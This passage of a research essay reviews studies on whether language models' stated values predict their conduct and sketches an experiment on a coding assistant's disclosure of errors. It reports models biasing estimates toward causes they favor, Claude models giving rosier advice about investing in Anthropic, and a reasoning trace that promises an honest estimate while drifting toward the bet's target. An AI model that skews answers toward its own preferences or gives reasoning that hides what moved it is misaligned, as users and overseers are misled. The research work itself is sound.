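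*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) also left the models' values alone and varied only the prompt. In one task, the user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of some quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate is above a certain number, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. The other version swaps the two causes. The bet doesn't affect the true number, so the estimates should be the same in both versions. But most of the models gave higher estimates when a high estimate led to the good donation.

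Another task comes closer to comparing what models endorse with what they do. The researchers asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had said they preferred. They remained biased even when they had a clock they could use to make a random choice.

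These results seem to contradict Zhou and Ackerman's, but the tasks differ in what a model has to do to bring about the outcome it prefers. In the giraffe task, the model's estimate decides where the money goes, and moving it by a few million is easy when nobody knows the right answer. In the writing competition, the model has to write a better text than a rival. Preferences may easily sway a choice between two acceptable answers without making a model work harder. This explanation fits the split that Slama and colleagues found between advice and refusals on one side and task performance on the other.

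The studies also used different kinds of outcomes. Betley and colleagues compared a good cause with a bad one. Three of Zhou and Ackerman's four categories compared sets of saved lives, so even the low-ranked outcome was good. When Zhou and Ackerman attached a harmful outcome to winning, the texts got worse. They chose the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, without using each model's own ranking, so the result may reflect safety training more than preferences.

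Betley and colleagues tested the most advanced models, which Zhou and Ackerman had left out because of the cost. Their results varied considerably from one company's models to another's. For instance, Claude models gave a lower probability that an AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was considering investing in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias toward their own developer. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tasks by testing Claude models first, so the comparison may make Claude look worse than tasks chosen another way would.

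One finding does not fit easily with this explanation. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. But completing the transfer is itself the preferred outcome, whereas writing a good essay only makes the preferred outcome more likely. A direct test would rank the preferences in advance and use the same ones in both kinds of task.

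In some of their tasks, Betley and colleagues also infer a model's values from its bias. If Claude is more optimistic about an investment in Anthropic, they take this as a sign that it favors Anthropic. This inference is reasonable for showing that users can be misled, which is their main concern, but it can't show that a stated value predicts conduct, because the conduct is the evidence for the value. In the leisure task, they avoid this problem by asking for the model's preferences separately.

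### Reasoning about values before acting

If a model fails to act on its values because it answers too quickly, having it reason first should help. Rakshit and colleagues tested this with 4,941 scenarios in which a user asks for advice. They first asked each model which of Schwartz's ten values its advice would encourage or discourage. In separate runs, the model gave its advice either immediately or after writing out four steps of reasoning. Two other language models then identified the values in the advice. Because the experiment changes only whether the model reasons, it tests the values the model already has.

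The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values in 500 of the scenarios, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate advice | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Advice after reasoning | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Random labels | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three models and slightly better in one. In GPT-4o, values such as power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice that followed, while security and universalism were more likely to carry over. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that developers' training favors socially acceptable answers, which would keep the more self-interested values out of the advice.

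The scores need some caution because they average the results for encouraged, neutral and discouraged values equally, even when a model almost never discourages a value. A model that nearly always endorses benevolence, and nearly always gives benevolent advice, can therefore score poorly on it. This may partly explain why GPT-4o scored close to random on benevolence although it often endorsed it.

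Xu and colleagues also found that reasoning helped little. When they asked models to explain the belief behind a choice before making it, the share of matching answers rose from 76% to 79% for GPT-4 and from 66% to 69% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but fell from 54% to 48% for ChatGLM3-6B. The explanations were often sensible but didn't agree with the models' answers to the word questions.

Rakshit and colleagues also found that correcting the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did. In both cases, one program compared the values in the text with a target set of values, a second planned corrections, and a third rewrote the text. After the reasoning was corrected, the model used the new version to write new advice.

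If the reasoning had controlled the advice, correcting the reasoning should have worked almost as well as correcting the advice. The result is therefore evidence that the values in a model's written reasoning have limited influence on its answer. But the comparison favors correcting the advice, because the rewriting programs fixed mismatches found by the same tool that scored the final result. That tool agreed only moderately well with human labels (a kappa of about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

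A model's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced its answer. In one of the giraffe runs that Betley and colleagues reproduce, the donation went to a good cause only if the estimate was below 40 million. The summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning begins with a dismissal of the bet as attempted manipulation and a promise of an honest estimate. The estimate then drops from 54 million spots to 48 million, 41 million, and finally 36 million. A Qwen model was given the same kind of bet, but the good cause required an estimate above 16.5 million. It wrote in its reasoning that it should aim for a higher number to support the good cause, and answered 27 million.

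## What such a result would show about an AI's endorsements

Suppose the company runs the full experiment on its coding assistant, with repeated training runs and every comparison group, and finds that the copies trained to endorse disclosing errors disclose more of them. This would show that the training changes behavior. It is harder to say whether the result would show anything about the assistant's endorsements or values.

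### What an experiment adds to comparing words with conduct

Researchers usually test a model's statements by checking whether they agree with its conduct. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this for beliefs in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 questions about every case, such as how likely the disease was, whether to test the patient, and whether to accept a bet on the answer. From some of these answers, they inferred a single number for how strongly the model "believed" that, say, the patient was ill, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. One stated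 probability was nearly as useful for this as all the other answers together.

A capable model's statements about a case are therefore a good guide to its decisions about that case. But nobody had retrained these models to state different probabilities, so the results can't show whether their decisions would have changed too. A developer who trains an assistant to endorse honesty, hoping that it will then behave honestly, needs to know whether changing what a model states also changes what it does. Randomized experiments answered this kind of question for exercise and drinking, and they can answer it for AI models too.

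The design also suits models better than people in one respect. A researcher can return a model to an earlier point and let it continue again to see how often its answer changes, which a psychologist can't do with a person. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then sampled several answers after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before.

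### Two effects of one cause

Fine-tuning on first-person statements might raise both the endorsement and the disclosure rate even if neither affects the other. Two causal structures fit the same result:

- Chain: fine-tuning → endorsement → disclosure
- Fork: endorsement ← fine-tuning → disclosure

In the chain, the training makes the assistant endorse disclosure, which leads it to disclose more. In the fork, the training changes endorsement and disclosure separately. Comparison with a control group that gets neutral fine-tuning can't distinguish the chain from the fork, because in both cases the treated copies will endorse disclosure more and disclose more than the neutral ones.

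To tell the chain from the fork, the researcher can keep the fine-tuning and remove only the endorsement. She finds the direction in the model's activations that matches the endorsement, as she would for steering, and erases it in half of the fine-tuned copies while they work. In the worked example, neutral copies disclosed 60% of errors and fine-tuned copies 66%. If erasing the direction returns the endorsement to its old level, disclosure should fall back to 60% under the chain and stay at 66% under the fork. A result of 64% would mean that about a third of the 6 points came through the endorsement. She should also erase a random direction in another group of copies, since erasing anything may make a model work less well.

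Researchers have used this method on simpler questions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that finding information in a model's activations is only correlational evidence that the model uses it. They cite an experiment in which erasing information about whether a noun was singular or plural made the model worse at matching verbs to subjects. Wu and colleagues did half of the equivalent test for beliefs about the self. When they removed the part of the training specific to one belief, that belief's share of Llama's choices with the same tone fell from 51.1% to 44.8%. Removing the part specific to another belief left it at 49.9%. They checked only the questionnaire. Also checking whether the model still said "I don't know" to questions it could answer would have tested the chain against the fork.

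Erasing a direction, like steering, can be fat-handed, because it may also remove a tendency to apologize that itself led the assistant to mention errors. The researcher could check by weakening the endorsement in a second way, such as further training with different wording, and seeing whether disclosure falls by a similar amount.

The diagrams also simplify what an endorsement is. In a fresh conversation the assistant has not yet said anything about disclosure, so no such statement can affect its work. Likewise, circling a 6 on a questionnaire doesn't make a person go to the gym. The trials rest on the assumption that the answer reflects something that does affect what people do. "Endorsement" in the diagrams therefore has to mean whatever inside the model makes it endorse disclosure when asked.

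Reading the diagrams this way weakens the objection somewhat. Suppose one internal change makes the assistant both endorse disclosure and disclose. Its statements then don't cause the disclosure, but they are a reliable sign of what does. Wu and colleagues use "belief" in roughly this sense, for a pattern of responses that behaves as psychological theory says a belief should. The internal change would be what the researcher was looking for. The objection holds only if the training made two unconnected changes, one to what the assistant says about disclosure and one to how it reports its work.

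Assistants that keep notes are an exception, because their statements can directly affect their behavior. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) suggests that the best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a sentence written in its memory. If the coding assistant has saved the sentence "I tell users about my errors" and reads it before each job, the researcher can delete it and count how many errors the assistant discloses.

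### Following an instruction or keeping to a role

A model may also act on a statement without endorsing it in any meaningful sense, because a sentence about its values can work as an instruction or a role to play. The prompts in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment included nothing about what to value, but calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" led to better essays in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. It made little difference to translations (54%).

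Models don't follow such prompts perfectly. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had models decide whether patients had a disease, with the option of deferring the decision. They inferred from the choices how much more heavily each model weighed a missed diagnosis than a false alarm. They then instructed the models to weigh the two errors in particular ways, and every model had trouble doing so. But Smolin and Wilder compared three models of different ability on similar instructions, and the strongest followed them most closely. If that pattern holds, it will become harder to tell an endorsement from an instruction as models improve.

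One way to make progress is to ask what the disclosure is for. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention behind an action by the outcomes that give the agent its reason for it. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start it, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. Formally, an agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes *Y* if there is some other policy π′ for which

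expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with *Y* guaranteed

"Guaranteed" means that *Y* turns out as it would have under π. No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the condition, which excludes side effects.

Researchers rarely know an AI system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a definition based on behavior: the system intended an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always chooses the best policy, however its environment changes, and switches only when it gains by doing so. They apply the behavioral definition to a program that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the end, so it had not been trying to get the coin. A program trained with coins in varying places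 changed course.

The researcher could add a note telling the coding assistant that an automatic check has already sent the user a full report of the error. If the assistant then mentions the error less often, it was probably mentioning it partly to inform the user. If it mentions the error just as often, it may be following a rule about what reports contain, although a scrupulously honest person might also mention the error again.

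The test has two weaknesses. First, an added sentence may change more than the researcher intended. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the danger of the request more obvious, but the definition, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. Second, an instruction can produce an intention in this sense. When Ward and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", it dropped hints until the user said the word, and kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. GPT-4 passed the test for intending this outcome, but this doesn't show that it valued hearing the word.

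The researcher therefore still needs to test the copies without the instruction, and a conflicting instruction is a more demanding test. She could train one group of copies to endorse disclosure, tell a second group of neutral copies to disclose, and adjust the wording of that order until both groups disclose equally often. She would then ask both groups for a short, upbeat report. If only the trained copies kept mentioning errors, it would be harder to explain their behavior as obedience to the prompt.

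Acting from a role doesn't always rule out holding a value. A nurse may tell patients the truth partly because that is what nurses do, and still value honesty. We would doubt that she did if she lied as soon as she took off her uniform. In the same way, the role objection matters most when an AI's conduct disappears in a new role. Wu and colleagues found that their models' answers kept part of the shift when the role changed, but did not repeat the conduct tasks in the new roles. The philosopher Keith Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that people ask and answer questions for reasons, and asks whether language models do too. An assistant that discloses errors only because the prompt says to has a different reason from one that discloses them so that the user can fix the program.

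### Endorsing a value and intending an act

The exercise and drinking trials changed intentions to do one particular thing. An endorsement such as "I value honesty" is a general evaluation, closer to what reasoned-action theories call an attitude. Attitudes come before intentions in the causal chain, and Wicker's 1969 review found that people's general attitudes predict their behavior poorly.

The closer human parallel may therefore be the trials that changed attitudes. In the 2016 review by Sheeran's team, these trials raised intentions by 0.48 and behavior by 0.38. Behavior moved about 80% as much as intention, a larger share than in the trials selected for changing intentions. That result may not carry over to the experiment on models, because the trials mostly changed attitudes to particular health behaviors, such as going to a screening. The review can't show how far behavior follows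 from evaluations as broad as valuing honesty.

The researcher can address much of this by writing endorsements at two levels. "I value honesty" is general, while "I tell users when my code has an error" names an act and is close to an intention. If training on the specific sentence changes how often the assistant discloses errors and training on the general one doesn't, the endorsement of honesty was too general to affect this act. If training on the general sentence also changes disclosure, along with how the assistant answers questions about its sources or its confidence, the general value probably affects more behavior than the specific commitment could.

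Yamin and colleagues' study of diagnosis asked models for the relative cost of the two kinds of error, both in general and for particular patients, in case concrete examples made the answers more accurate. The models still had difficulty describing the costs that best explained their choices, and these inferred costs predicted later choices much better than the stated ones did. A model may therefore base its decisions on a different trade-off from the one it states.

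Some endorsements are about the speaker's own motives, such as "I'm glad that I care about honesty". The exercise trials had no equivalent. A man may fully intend to run and dislike the vanity that motivates him, and a questionnaire about running wouldn't record that dislike. Disclosing errors isn't a good test of this kind of endorsement, because an assistant could do it whether or not it approved of its reason for doing so. A better test is what the assistant does when it can affect the motive. For instance, if a user asks it to write training examples for its successor, the researcher could count how many of them reward honest reports.

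### When nothing happens

If the trained copies disclose no more errors than the neutral ones, the assistant's endorsements may be empty, but a weak treatment or an insensitive task could also produce that result. Millière and Buckner point out more generally that a system can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, training on "incapable" and on "worthless" each changed some conduct more than training on the other beliefs did, but training on "unlovable" had no clear effect of its own. It made models expect more negative treatment from others, but only slightly more than training on the other beliefs did, and several other measures changed after any negative training. A team that studied only "unlovable" and looked for conduct specific to it might have reported that the content of a self-description hardly matters. Every version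 of the models also refused between 94% and 100% of harmful requests. Safety training may have fixed some conduct too firmly for a small treatment to change it.

The manipulation check and the positive control deal with part of this. Zhou and Ackerman had both, and they also compared the texts more finely, on features such as length, vocabulary and depth of argument. Asking for more effort made reports on technical failures about 66 words longer and changed several other features. Promising an outcome that the model had ranked highly changed none of them reliably. It would be hard to attribute that null result to judges missing a small improvement.

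A researcher who finds no effect should also report the largest effect that her data can't rule out. Suppose that the training raised endorsement by 35 points, as in the worked example, and the two groups' disclosure rates were equal. With 12 copies in each group and a standard deviation of 4.4 points between training runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 4 points. She could then rule out any effect larger than about a tenth of the change in endorsement. With two copies in each group, the interval would run from −19 to 19, so she would have learned almost nothing.

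### Whether to expect half

In the human trials, behavior changed roughly half as much as intention. The main argument for using that ratio as the standard for a model is fairness. People who intend to exercise often don't, and we still say that they intended to. A critic who calls an assistant's endorsement meaningless because its conduct changed only half as much would have to say the same of most human resolutions. The ratio is also one of the few measurements of how far conduct follows a changed commitment in beings who everyone agrees have commitments.

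The arguments against it are stronger. The human figure is uncertain because it includes effects that didn't pass through intention, and removing them by the rough method used earlier cuts it to about a quarter. It is also a ratio of *d* values, which don't carry over to models. The exercise table from Rhodes and de Bruijn allows a rough comparison in percentage points. If intention caused the whole difference in exercise between people who intended to exercise and those who didn't, persuading 100 people would change the behavior of about 45, compared with 17 for the invented assistant.

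Even if the two shortfalls were measured in the same units, they would have different causes. People forget, run out of time, or have old habits to overcome, whereas the assistant has the error in front of it and needs to write only one more sentence. A ratio of one half would be disappointing for such an easy act. A high ratio can also be worthless as evidence. Adding "always report your errors" to the prompt might raise both the stated endorsement and the conduct to nearly 100%, but the objection about instructions would still fully apply.

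The figure could mislead researchers who used it to plan their experiments. A researcher who expected disclosure to rise by half of 35 points would calculate that two copies per group were enough, but she would need about 34 per group to detect an effect a fifth of that size. If the true effect were 6 points, an experiment with two copies per group would probably miss it, and she might report that endorsements have no effect.

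A better comparison is with the effect of an explicit instruction in the same experiment. In the worked example, training the endorsement had about a fifth of that effect. To compare the assistant with people, a researcher could give human programmers the same half-finished programs, randomly assign some of them to read a message in favor of disclosing errors, and report the changes for both the programmers and the assistant in percentage points.

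### Whether acting on an endorsement amounts to valuing something

Even if the experiment meets all these objections and the endorsement does affect conduct, philosophers disagree about whether the assistant values disclosure. Most of their writing concerns beliefs and desires, but the arguments extend fairly directly to values.

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman give roughly this definition in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025), which Smolin and Wilder quote. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald use the same idea to argue that a model's novel uses of names may be evidence that it has attitudes. *AI Wellbeing* gives the example of a software agent that organizes a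 Valentine's Day party. Little besides the goal of holding the party connects the many conversations the agent has during its day.

On this view, a positive result is some evidence that the assistant values disclosure, but one kind of conduct is only a small part of the pattern. The evidence would be stronger if the same assumption predicted how the assistant handles doubtful sources and requests to hide a mistake. The difference between the chain and the fork would hardly matter, because words and conduct that fit together are equally predictable whether one internal change or two produced them. Smolin and Wilder are more cautious about their own results, and accept that a skeptic could agree with every prediction and still deny that the models believe anything.

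Other philosophers treat an effect on conduct as necessary. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions for the first, but find the evidence on the second inconclusive. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out four conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as a belief. It should be accurate, cohere with the system's other representations, occur across different subjects, and typically help to produce what the system does. Values aren't accurate or inaccurate in the same way, but the other three conditions apply to them easily. A positive result in the experiment would show only that the last condition is met. A well-controlled null result would be evidence that it isn't met, though not conclusive evidence, because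 the condition says "typically" and people also sometimes fail to act on values they hold.

An effect on conduct may also not be enough to show that an AI cares about what it endorses. *Desire homuncularism* says most people deny that AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, truly cares about winning because its goal is "thin", like a thermostat's. A company's single goal of profit has the same fault, since someone could satisfy it by altering numbers in a spreadsheet. A volunteer club would be much harder to fool, because its members care about it for different reasons. An assistant that stops mentioning errors whenever a log file contains the words "user notified" would have a thin goal. The researcher can test for this by giving some copies a plainly false log entry and seeing whether they tell the user about the error anyway.

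For some philosophers, the experiment doesn't bear on the question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. If so, the assistant's "I value honesty" isn't a claim about honesty, whatever effects it has, just as a password can open a door without asserting anything. The experiment would still show the company which sentences change the assistant's conduct, which may be all the company needs. The result also wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that valuing requires conscious experience, because the experiment doesn't measure experience. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls for more caution in attributing consciousness to language models than in attributing beliefs and desires.

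In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a talk announced by the Simons Foundation, David Chalmers describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These terms let a researcher ask whether the assistant has a quasi-desire to inform users without first deciding whether it has a mind. But Chalmers also argues that the thing we talk to is best understood as an entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not as the model itself. On his account, a fresh conversation removes the earlier statement but also brings in a different quasi-agent. If copies of the assistant disclosed more errors after endorsing disclosure in the same conversation, but no more in a new one, the researcher might say that the endorsement had no lasting effect on the model, while Chalmers could say that the first quasi-agent acted on its endorsement and the second never made one.
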